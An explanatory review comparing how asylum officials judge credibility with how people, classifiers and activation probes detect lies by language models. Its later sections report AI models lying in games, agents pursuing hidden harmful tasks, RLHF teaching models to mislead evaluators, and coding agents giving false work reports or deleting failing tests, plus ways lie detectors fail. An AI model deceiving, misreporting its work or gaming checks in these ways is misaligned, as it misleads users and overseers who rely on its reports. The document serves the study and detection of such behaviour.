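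Officials may also rely on behavior more than they say. In a 1992 study of German police officers who handled rape cases, most named inconsistency and implausibility as signs of lying. But the researcher's analysis of their interviews showed that they seldom used those signs and instead reported relying on how the victim behaved. Asylum officials may be more careful, but a questionnaire alone can't show whether they are.

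An August 2026 Uppsala University paper, *Does it matter which Migration Agency official handles or decides an asylum*, reported that Swedish officials' grant rates did not differ significantly by the official's sex, legal training or experience. Two equally experienced officials could still decide the same case differently, and similar grant rates don't show that officials are granting the right claims.

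Officials may nevertheless be very confident. In early results from a survey by Psych-AID (2025), a research project on asylum interviews, seven judges and five officials estimated that 92 percent of asylum decisions in their country were accurate. Twelve people are too few to represent the profession, and the project aims to survey 150. Probably no one can know the true figure, because officials seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong.

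### Telling decision-makers to ignore demeanor

In 2020, Rehaag and Evans Cameron asked 284 Canadian law students to decide whether a refugee claimant was really gay. Everyone read the same evidence, but some also saw a photograph of the claimant. Students believed him 88.0 percent of the time when the photograph showed a man who fit stereotypes of gay men, 75.5 percent when it showed a man who fit stereotypes of straight men, and 85.3 percent when there was no photograph. Only one student mentioned the claimant's appearance in the written reasons.

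The same students also decided another case, about a claimant's demeanor in recorded testimony. The researchers had meant the two cases to be independent. But of the students who believed the claimant in the demeanor case, 80 percent believed the gay claimant, compared with 87 percent of those who disbelieved that claimant. The gap could be due to chance, or some students may have expected a false claim to follow a genuine one. Because one case might have influenced the other, it was hard to tell what effect the instructions about demeanor had, so the researchers decided to run the demeanor case again.

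Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Katrina Friesen published the new experiment in 2025. The participants were 275 of the 283 students in a course. Each acted as the decision-maker in a simplified refugee hearing, judged whether the claimant was credible or deceptive, and wrote reasons. Only some received a written instruction not to rely on the claimant's "appearance, presentation and demeanour."

The instruction had no significant effect on whether participants believed the claimant, how confident they were or how thoroughly they justified their decisions. But those who received it cited appearance, presentation and demeanor significantly less often in their reasons.

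Evans Cameron and colleagues worry that the instruction drove these factors "underground." Participants may have been just as influenced by the claimant's manner but left it out of their reasons, deliberately or without realizing it. In a real case, this would make the decision harder to challenge, because a lawyer can't rebut an impression the official didn't mention. Jurors who receive a similar instruction don't give reasons anyway, so an appeal court has no less to review if they don't mention demeanor.

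The experiment doesn't prove that this happened. Participants may really have given demeanor less weight and reached the same conclusion from the rest of the testimony. With 275 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in the share who believed the claimant. A better test would show everyone the same testimony, delivered calmly to one group and nervously to the other, and give half of each group the instruction. If the instruction works, it should shrink the difference between how many people believe the calm claimant and how many believe the nervous one. If that difference stays the same and only the reasons people give change, the researchers' fear is justified.

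The photographs in the 2020 experiment provide some evidence that people leave such influences out of their reasons. But in a 2026 experiment with 383 participants, also on claims based on sexual orientation, it made no difference this time whether the applicant fit the stereotype (Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues, *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments*). The best predictor of whether participants believed the applicant was how moral they thought he was, though this may mean only that people who believe a man also think well of him. Participants were more suspicious of applicants who seemed competent, whereas observers in ordinary lie-detection experiments tend to trust competent speakers.

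Toronto Metropolitan University's *Other Project Publications* describes a study in which Canadian refugee lawyers agreed that stereotypes and emotion regularly affect decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. Lawyers see many hearings, but they can only guess what an adjudicator was thinking, and having just lost a case may bias some of them.

An agency could have one official interview the applicant and another decide the claim from the transcript, without seeing the applicant. The interviewer would have to record what the applicant said and leave out remarks such as "seemed evasive." The deciding official could not ask her own questions, so she would need a way to send the case back for another interview.

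### One interview, from questions to decision

Suppose an Iranian schoolteacher seeks asylum in Britain. He says that security officers arrested him after a teachers' protest, held him in a building near the bus station and beat him. He gives a short first interview through one interpreter and a longer second one through another. In the second, he looks at the table and speaks in a flat voice.

The official should first let the applicant tell his whole story without interrupting. She can then ask about things he would probably have noticed, such as how he got into the building, whom he shared a cell with and what happened on the day of his release. She should also tell him about any inconsistency that might count against him, because he may be able to explain it.

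| Problem | How it might arise in an honest account | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| He first dated the arrest to March, then to April | The Iranian month of Farvardin runs from about March 21 to April 20 | Ask for the date in the Iranian calendar |
| He was held for "two weeks," then for "eleven days" | People often estimate how long something lasted | Give it almost no weight |
| He mentioned the beating only in the second interview | Shame, or nobody asked | Check the questions in the first interview |
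| He waited four months before fleeing | He needed money, or thought the danger had passed | Ask where he slept and what he did |
| He first said the police held him, then the army | An interpreter's mistake | Check the recording, then ask him to explain |

In 2002, Jane Herlihy and colleagues reported that when they interviewed refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about the same events, the two accounts often differed, more in minor details than in central ones. If an asylum seeker changes his account of how long he was detained, that is therefore weak evidence of lying. A change in his account of who detained him is more serious if the interpreter didn't cause it, although he may not have known which force the men belonged to.

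Officials often give too much weight to a delay in fleeing. Evans Cameron studied 303 Canadian refusals in *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee* and found that adjudicators cited the claimant's response to danger in 63 percent of them. They often compared claimants with an imagined sensible person who would leave at once and ask for protection in the first safe country. But people in danger may stay to look after a parent or because they can't believe that anyone would kill them.

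Next, the official should check reports about the country to see whether there was a teachers' protest in that town in the spring and whether security forces use a building near the bus station. If national newspapers covered the protest, the claimant's knowledge of it proves little, because anyone could have read about it. If he describes a side entrance that only an obscure report mentions, his account is better evidence. The absence of any report proves little if journalists can't work in the town.

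Some invented figures illustrate how much each point matters. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the applicant made up the arrest. If 70 percent of people who make up such stories give inconsistent dates, compared with 60 percent of honest people, his inconsistent dates raise that chance only to 33 percent. If 10 percent of dishonest applicants and 40 percent of honest ones could describe the side entrance, his description then lowers it to 11 percent. If the official also felt that the applicant was lying, and was as accurate as the typical observer in experiments, the chance would rise only to 13 percent.

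She would still not know whether the authorities remain interested in him. He could be truthful about the arrest and safe to return, or he could have exaggerated the beating and still be in danger because of his politics.

### Unavoidable judgments and the two kinds of error

Someone has to decide whether to believe an asylum applicant. In the foreword to Granhag and Landström (2017), a guide for Swedish migration officials, Anders Stening writes that oral accounts are unavoidable as evidence and that officials must be able to deal with them. But an official can assess an account without assessing the applicant's face. Leggatt drew much the same distinction in *SS (Sri Lanka)*.

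The officials' reply is more persuasive when the dispute is about sincerity itself. If a man says he has converted to Christianity or is gay, the official has to decide what he believes or feels, which she can't learn from a country report. She can ask how his life has changed and talk to people who know him. But judging the content of his answers can also lead to mistakes. Several students in the 2020 experiment disbelieved the claimant because he might have fathered a child as a teenager, and one wrote that gay people "cannot have sex with girls."

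When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the decision depends on which mistake is worse. A wrongful refusal can send someone back to prison, torture or death. A wrongful grant lets someone who doesn't qualify stay, uses resources meant for refugees and may weaken public support for asylum. According to Evans Cameron and colleagues, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal has held that it is worse to disbelieve a truthful claimant than to believe a liar.

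Officials who judge asylum claims by demeanor often make the worse kind of error, which is refusing an honest applicant. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants are honest and that officials refuse everyone who looks dishonest to them. If they made errors at the same rates as the typical observer, they would refuse 273 honest applicants and 141 liars, and the other 159 liars would succeed.

If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, an official should refuse only when she is more than 80 percent sure that the claim is false. Yet Canadian adjudicators decide whether a claimant's account is true on the balance of probabilities, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Canadian law partly makes up for this by presuming that sworn testimony is true unless there is a reason to doubt it. For claims made since June 28, 2022, Britain has also required applicants to prove on the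 balance of probabilities that they fear persecution. Before then, they only had to show a reasonable likelihood. A higher standard of proof makes it more likely that an official's faint impression of dishonesty will decide a close case.

Evans Cameron goes further in an article that was under review in 2026. She argues that people who supply officials with psychological research should select it to guard against wrongful refusals, much as criminal law protects defendants more than prosecutors. Helping applicants more may be justified if wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful approvals. But officials who discovered that someone had left out unfavorable findings might stop trusting the rest, including the evidence that looking at the table is not a sign of lying.

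## Judging from text whether a language model is lying

Someone who reads a chat with a language model usually sees everything the model produced, unlike an official who decides an asylum claim from a transcript without seeing or hearing the applicant. The reader may have to decide from the text alone whether the model is telling the truth, and researchers have begun to test how well people can do so.

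### What counts as a lie by a model

Whether a person is lying depends on what they believe and intend. Nobody knows whether language models have beliefs or intentions in that sense, so the definition of a lie needs adjusting. A model lies when, to mislead, it contradicts what someone has told it or what it otherwise represents as true.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a document that lists a laptop's battery life as four hours. If the chatbot tells a customer that the battery lasts ten hours, which makes a sale more likely, it is lying. If the document wrongly lists ten hours and the chatbot repeats it, that is an error. It is also an error if the chatbot has no information and makes up a figure, which researchers call a hallucination. If the customer asks the chatbot to play a dishonest salesman in a comedy sketch, a false figure is role-play, because the customer knows not to believe it.

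Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoid the question of intention by borrowing an approach from research on animal behavior. They call a model's message deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and would help the model carry out its instructions if the recipient believed it. They tested 18 models in simple two-player games, in which a model privately chose option A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some versions of the game, although nobody had told it to deceive. Models generally did so more often when it could win them points. The researchers could verify that these messages were false because they had a record of each choice.

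Deception is broader than lying, since a model can also mislead someone with true statements. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), people rated how deceptive dialogues were. Their ratings agreed best with a measure of how far the listener's final beliefs were from the truth.

Experiments on human judges seldom have a record as clear as Taylor and Bergen's. Usually the researchers tell a model to deceive, so they know its role but not which of its statements are false. The people judging it may know they are playing a game, but they are trying to find out the truth, unlike the audience of a comedy sketch. Such experiments can show whether people recognize lies a model was told to tell, but not whether they would recognize a lie that nobody asked for.

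In text, the closest equivalent to demeanor is style, which includes a model's tone, how confident it sounds, how often it hedges or apologizes, and whether it deflects questions. None of these has a fixed meaning. A model may hedge because it lacks information, or apologize for a correct answer because the user disputed it.

### An interrogation game

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that the researchers ran for three days at an Italian science festival. In the game's story, one of two chatbots has committed an offense, such as sending an insulting email from the festival's account. The player could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which to shut off. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One had instructions always to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Each had to persuade the player to shut the other one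 off.

Players were right in 235 of 415 verdicts, or 56.6 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 52 to 61 percent, so the players were probably a little better than chance. The interval was calculated as if the games were independent, which they may not have been if some people played more than once.

Players knew that exactly one of the two chatbots was deceptive, so truth bias could not affect the result. They could also compare the two, which is easier than judging one speaker alone. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 56.6 percent on pairs corresponds to about 55 percent on single speakers and to a *d′* of 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging people. The confidence interval is wide, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the festival players seem to have been about as good at judging chatbots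 as people are at judging strangers.

The deceptive chatbot wrote differently from the honest one.

| Feature of the answers | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Share with a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Average number of question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features and on the use of ellipses. It picked the deceptive chatbot 75.6 percent of the time in games outside its training data. Question marks helped it most, because the deceptive chatbot often answered the detective's question with another question. Simply choosing the chatbot that wrote less was right 60.8 percent of the time.

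The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The classifier learned from more than 300 games labeled with the right answer, while a festival visitor may have played only once. Players might improve with practice and feedback, although feedback alone has done very little to help people detect human liars.

The deceptive chatbot's style may also depend heavily on its instructions. In all three of the game's cases, the researchers told it to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the offense or when it happened. A chatbot following that instruction will tend to answer questions with questions. Without it, a deceptive model might give a direct, false answer, and the classifier would lose its best cue.

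### Accusations and extra questions

In 37 percent of the games, the player directly accused a chatbot, for example of lying. These players were right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for players who made no accusation. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because an accusation lets the deceptive chatbot give a convincing denial. Candussio and colleagues also suggest that players who accuse a chatbot have already made up their minds and stopped testing their theory.

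Asking more questions did not seem to help either. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the overall average. Players who asked about specific facts in the case, such as access logs, did slightly worse than those who didn't. People who are unsure may ask more questions, so questioning could still help. But the results resemble those for questioning human speakers.

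The honest chatbot sometimes had something to hide too. In a case about stolen bank passwords, it had been shut down for an hour around the time of the theft. Its instructions called the shutdown very embarrassing and told it to mention it only if the detective asked about that period. Players were right about this case 55.4 percent of the time.

They scored lowest, 46.7 percent, when the deceptive chatbot was a villain disguised as a superhero and had to keep up a false identity as well as a false alibi, but the differences between the cases were not statistically significant.

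Running the experiment at a festival made it easy to find players but hard to control conditions. The players varied in age, and the researchers did not know how much experience they had with chatbots. Players lost nothing by being wrong. The results also come from one model, in one language, with three invented cases. They are good evidence that people can overlook a difference in style between two chatbots, but not that deceptive models in general write this way.

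### Reading transcripts of deceptive assistants

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked people to judge records of what an AI system had said and done. The participants were paid online workers from a pool of fact-checkers. They answered the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" about transcripts from three collections:

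- In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does a routine job, such as organizing emails, and may also carry out a harmful hidden task, such as leaking sensitive information.
- In Web of Lies, an assistant discusses a factual question with a user and may argue for the wrong answer.
- In Hidden Agenda, a friendly tutor may try to get a user to do something unsafe, such as click on a suspicious link.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged each of the same transcripts 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer for each. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would be right about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

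| Collection | Individual people | Majority vote of people | GPT-5-mini | Calling everything suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 67% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |
| Hidden Agenda | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |

The last column uses the mix of transcripts in each full collection, while the scores come from 60 to 64 transcripts in each, so small differences mean little. But on SHADE-Arena, both the people and GPT-5-mini did clearly worse than they would have by calling every transcript suspicious. Someone who called a random third of those transcripts suspicious would score about 44 percent, so the human result is what one would expect from readers who trusted most transcripts and couldn't tell them apart.

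Some of their apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. If an agent tried to leak information and failed, a reader who noticed the attempt and called it suspicious would have been marked wrong.

The other collections have different problems. The deceptive transcripts in Web of Lies all came from conversations in which the user abandoned the right answer or became much less sure of it, so readers saw no failed lies. In Hidden Agenda, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote most of each innocent conversation, including the user's side, so readers could have told innocent conversations from deceptive ones by the writing style without detecting any deception.

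People did best where they could judge what the assistant was doing. In Hidden Agenda, they noticed when a tutor kept steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address, though GPT-5-mini was better than they were at recognizing dangerous links. In SHADE-Arena, people caught familiar kinds of fraud, while GPT-5-mini caught sabotage buried in routine work, such as a wrong amount of money. Participants could also search the internet, so in Web of Lies they could look up the answer the assistant was arguing for. The scores of 73 and 78 percent are therefore weak evidence that people can detect insincerity from a model's tone. The participants' success was more like that of a judge who checks testimony against documents.

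GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate whether its verdict was right, and roughly the same is true of people judging other people. The model could also fail to address the question at all. When the researchers had it break difficult transcripts into smaller tasks, it turned a conversation in which a tutor was pushing a malicious link into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

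### When a model explains itself

A model can also make a false claim more believable by giving reasons for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements, which were news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true." After each rating, participants saw an AI system's honest or deceptive verdict and could change their minds. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

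Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. The second difference may arise partly because people who already believe a true headline have little room to become more convinced.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary by the researchers' own laboratory, adds that explanations had less influence when they were logically unrelated to the headline. This suggests that readers can partly protect themselves by checking whether the reasons support the conclusion, though the check won't expose a logically valid argument that starts from a false premise. Participants' confidence in their own knowledge didn't reliably protect them either, and in some cases the more confident ones were easier to mislead.

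The experiment measured persuasion, not lie detection, because participants judged the headlines and were not asked whether the AI was sincere. The model was not quite lying either. According to an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), the researchers chose the false conclusion and had GPT-3 supply reasons for it by continuing openings such as "This is false because..." Still, a reader who sees only the finished explanation faces the same problem as one who meets a real lie. The experiment also used GPT-3, a very old model by 2026 standards.

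### Werewolves, mafia and the trouble with role labels

Werewolf and Mafia are party games in which a few players secretly belong to a group that kills the others at night. By day, the players discuss who the killers might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. Researchers like these games because they know each player's role, but a role does not show whether a particular statement is a lie. A werewolf who says that another player voted against him may be telling the truth, and a villager who accuses an innocent player may be mistaken.

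In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. They say they did not verify whether any statement was true or false. They found that ordinary werewolves used more words expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, and also more words expressing uncertainty. The difference in certainty was about one extra expression in 1,350 words, which no reader would notice. The werewolves' language also seemed more emotional, but this depended almost entirely on the Chinese word for "too," as in "too much of a coincidence."

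Three people who did not know the players' roles rated 392 of the statements. They gave werewolves higher scores for emotional emphasis, excessive explanation, talking about themselves and presenting themselves as trustworthy. The raters did not guess who was a werewolf, so the study does not measure human accuracy. Five language models did guess, each seeing one statement at a time along with a few labeled examples. They were right 60.8 to 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

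Even these scores may have little to do with lying. Cui and colleagues found that a program could distinguish villagers from players with special roles on the same side, such as the seer, with 89.8 percent accuracy. These players have the same goal but different jobs and information, so they talk about different things. A model that recognizes werewolves may likewise be responding to what werewolves know and need to discuss.

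Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o agents with 28 played by people. They had another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript and name two suspects. It correctly named at least one of the two mafia members in 52.3 percent of the models' games and 58.6 percent of the people's. Random guessing would have done so in about 38 and 40 percent, respectively. They conclude that models are better than people at deceiving in conversation.

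The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially since the researchers counted each game several times, once for each day of play. They also treated everything a mafia member said as a lie. The models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's about 6, so GPT-4-Turbo may have found the models' games harder to judge for reasons unrelated to deception. Since no person judged either set of games, the study can't show that people would find the models harder to catch.

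### Weak signs and missed signs

The lens-model research suggests that people miss human lies mainly because the signs are weak. But the festival players had a usable sign in the chatbots' text. Candussio and colleagues think the players missed it because they concentrated on what the chatbots claimed and overlooked how the chatbots wrote.

Jurors make the opposite mistake when they study a witness's hands. But the players had only a short case file and two invented alibis, so they had little to check the chatbots' claims against, and style was more informative than usual.

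The contrast with human lies is smaller than it appears from the scores. Under the same assumptions as before, the classifier's 75.6 percent on pairs corresponds to about 69 percent on single speakers. Hartwig and Bond estimated 68 percent for formulas that combine several signs of human lying. The chatbots' style was therefore about as informative as the best combinations of human cues, but much easier to use because it includes features anyone can count, such as question marks.

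The players may also have paid attention to style. Nobody measured which features influenced them, and some may have noticed the hedges and taken them for honest caution. Researchers could test this by telling half the players to watch for returned questions and comparing the two groups' scores.

People seem to know something about how lies read. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite short personal accounts so that they would fool a lie-detection program. Both had up to ten tries and saw the program's verdict after each one. People made 52 percent of true accounts pass as lies, compared with 4 percent for Llama. Llama was better at making lies pass as truths, succeeding with 91 percent of them, compared with 53 percent for people.

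That experiment used a program to judge accounts given by people. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's style to expose deception, because a model can easily change its style. Someone who wanted a deceptive chatbot to pass the festival classifier could start by telling it to answer directly and stop asking questions. Newer models may not have GPT-4.1's habits, and none of these experiments tested whether people can catch a lie told by a model released in 2026.

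## Whether a model's apparent sincerity is worth anything, and what to check instead

The case against judging witnesses by their demeanor doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot's tone. Whether readers can learn anything from tone depends on whether signs of lying exist, whether they are consistent across models and prompts, whether a model can avoid them, and whether readers find out when they were wrong.

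### Comparing models with witnesses

Some models write differently when they deceive. A simple classifier correctly identified the deceptive chatbot at the Italian festival about three times in four, so on this point the case for judging honesty by style is at least as good for models as for people.

Signs that a model is lying may not last. Human faces and voices change little from one generation to the next, while a company can replace its model within months, and a new instruction can change a model's style immediately. Unlike courts, developers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and record when it lies. This lets them measure precisely how well a sign predicts lying, but only for that model under those conditions.

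A model's style is also easier to control than a witness's shaking voice. Instructions can remove signs of lying, and so can training, even if nobody intends it. If the people who rate answers dislike evasive ones, the model will produce fewer of them, whether or not its answers are true.

Readers get little feedback on whether a model's answers are right. A programmer may soon discover that code doesn't work, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never learn that the answer was wrong. The model, however, gets a lot of feedback during training on which answers people liked. It is like a witness who has testified before thousands of juries and learned each time which way of speaking worked.

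### How training shapes tone

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Training on approval can therefore make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem with references. Raters can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced by checking the references, but this kind of training usually skips that check because it is expensive.

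To test the effect on evaluators, Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
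| Questions, human ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming model trained on two simple tests because the researchers had found that evaluators relied on such tests. In all three cases, people approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The first model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

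Later work casts doubt on how typical this is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model was usually given only the beginning of each passage. In about 87 percent of cases, that was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

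Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that had produced the rise from 40.8 to 48.2 percent, using a newer model and the full passages. This time training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups, although they found shortened inputs in the programming task too. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as showing what can happen when a model lacks the information to be right and training rewards it for being persuasive.

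*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared versions of models before and after training on preferences and found no significant difference in how often they faked compliance with a request. The comparison included only six versions, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Whether style is still useful

A stylistic sign of lying arguably doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. A company that runs one model with fixed instructions could collect examples of its lies, learn their typical style and use that to decide which answers to check first. This would take very little effort.

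However, the company may not notice when the sign stops working. If the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the instructions, deceptive answers may read just like honest ones. Developers who train a model to avoid whatever a style detector flags may also end up with one that lies in a different style.

The company's plan is reasonable if it retests the detector after every change. An ordinary user can't do that, and even a detector as good as the festival classifier would raise a 10 percent suspicion to only about 20 percent. Users and developers can check a model in several ways that a court can't check a witness, and most of these are more informative than the model's tone.

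### Asking again, changing the incentive and comparing copies

One check is to ask a model the same question in several fresh sessions. A witness would remember the earlier answers, but a model normally has no access to them unless the service stores them. If someone asks five times when a small bridge opened and gets four different years, the model is probably making them up. Five identical answers make a random invention less likely, but the model may still be repeating an error from its training data or a lie that its instructions require.

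In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute built models that lie consistently. They trained one model to assume that the user was a woman and to deny having any information about the user's gender. Asking again would normally produce the same denial. But when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model used the feminine form for "I went." An indirect question can therefore reveal what a direct one doesn't, if the questioner has some idea of what the model is hiding.

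Changing the incentive can expose a lie that depends on who is asking or what is at stake. Another of Cooney and colleagues' models gave uncritical praise to users who seemed to be researchers at the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. Submitting the same essay under two identities would reveal the difference. This check misses lies the model tells everyone and lies prompted by an incentive the tester didn't think of.

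Incentives that produce lies are easy to create. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a game where admitting their secret role would probably make them lose, and every model lied about it at least once. Some models had only two trials, so the results are weak evidence of how often each one lies.

A tester can also give a confidential document to only one of two copies of a model, or compare a model with the version from before its latest training. Differences in their answers may show what the document or the training changed. There is little direct evidence on how well these comparisons expose lies. Agreement between copies is weak support for an answer, because they are likely to make the same errors.

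### A model that says it ran a test

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in the delivery dates. The agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all 42 tests passed. False or unsupported claims are common in such reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one such claim in 37 percent of them.

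In one real session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this ensured the tables would exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent's code had discarded every command for creating a table because each one began with a comment. A user who checked only whether the agent had changed the code would have believed the report.

The shop owner should get the log from the computer that ran the commands, rather than a copy the agent typed out, and then run the tests again.

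| What the records show | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|
| The agent never ran the tests | It claimed a check that it did not do |
| Three tests failed, and the agent did not run them again | The report contradicts a result the agent had received |
| All tests passed after the agent deleted the ones that failed | The report is misleading unless it mentions the deletion |
| All tests passed, but a test the agent never saw fails | The code is faulty, but the report was accurate |

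*DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by agents, makes a similar distinction. It counts a false report as deceptive only if the records show that the agent had evidence of a failure, unfinished work or a check it hadn't done. A hidden test can show that the code is faulty, but not that the agent had evidence of the fault.

Asking a fresh session whether the tests passed won't help, because it doesn't have the log, but changing the model's instructions might. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a system that reruns an agent's tests and records every change to its files. In its pilot study, a small model worked on tasks that were impossible to complete properly. When told to say so if the tests could not all pass, the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it called the work done in 4 of 12 runs, but it disclosed the problem each time. It hid no failures in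 36 runs, although with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could be as high as about 8 percent.

A program can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, compare 419 reports with the logs, using a list of common types of false claims. It scored 93 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

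If the checker were right about 93 percent of both good and bad reports, a warning would raise the probability of a false or unsupported claim from 37 to 89 percent. If readers judged reports by their tone as accurately as people judge strangers' honesty, a bad impression would raise it only to 42 percent. But the checker looks for claims that the records don't support, and many of those may be mistakes rather than lies.

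Tests and logs can also mislead. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that passed the tests even though the software library the user had asked for was unused or missing. Tests can also fail because of a fault in the program that runs them. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), such a fault affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid.

Demanding evidence also doesn't help if nobody examines it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote in a research report that it had cross-checked its results against a catalog of 44 items. The code contained no such catalog, but another model judging the report gave it full marks.

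### Reading activations

A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model gives true and false answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't do this because they have no access to the activations.

Probes can work well when researchers tell a model to lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers. Probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on larger ones, and over 90 percent on some models trained to reason step by step. However, the models defended wrong answers on instruction, which may differ from lying without being told to.

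An earlier study of instructed deception reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73 percent. Even so, if the probe did as well on other lies, a flag would raise the probability that an answer was deceptive from 10 percent to 89 percent.

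But probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a detector that analyzes a model's answers to unrelated questions. On lies the models were instructed to tell, the detectors' typical accuracy, averaged over truths and lies, was between 81 and 85 percent. On lies learned through training, one probe scored 65 percent and the other two detectors scored close to 50. Wen and colleagues similarly found that a method that was nearly perfect on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on their own model. Such a failure shows only that the probe found no sign of deception in the activations, which may still contain one.

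In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined what probes detect. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. The table gives results for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that a probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every comparison wrong scores 0.

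| What researchers used to train the probe | True answers from an ordinary assistant, false ones from a character | Both answers under the character's instructions | True answers that break a formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
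| Paired true and false chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first test, a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's instructions. When both answers followed the same instructions, some probes rated the false ones as more honest. One likely reason is that they were detecting obedience instead of honesty. In the last test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and most probes scored "[11]," which has the right brackets but the wrong sum, above "(13)."

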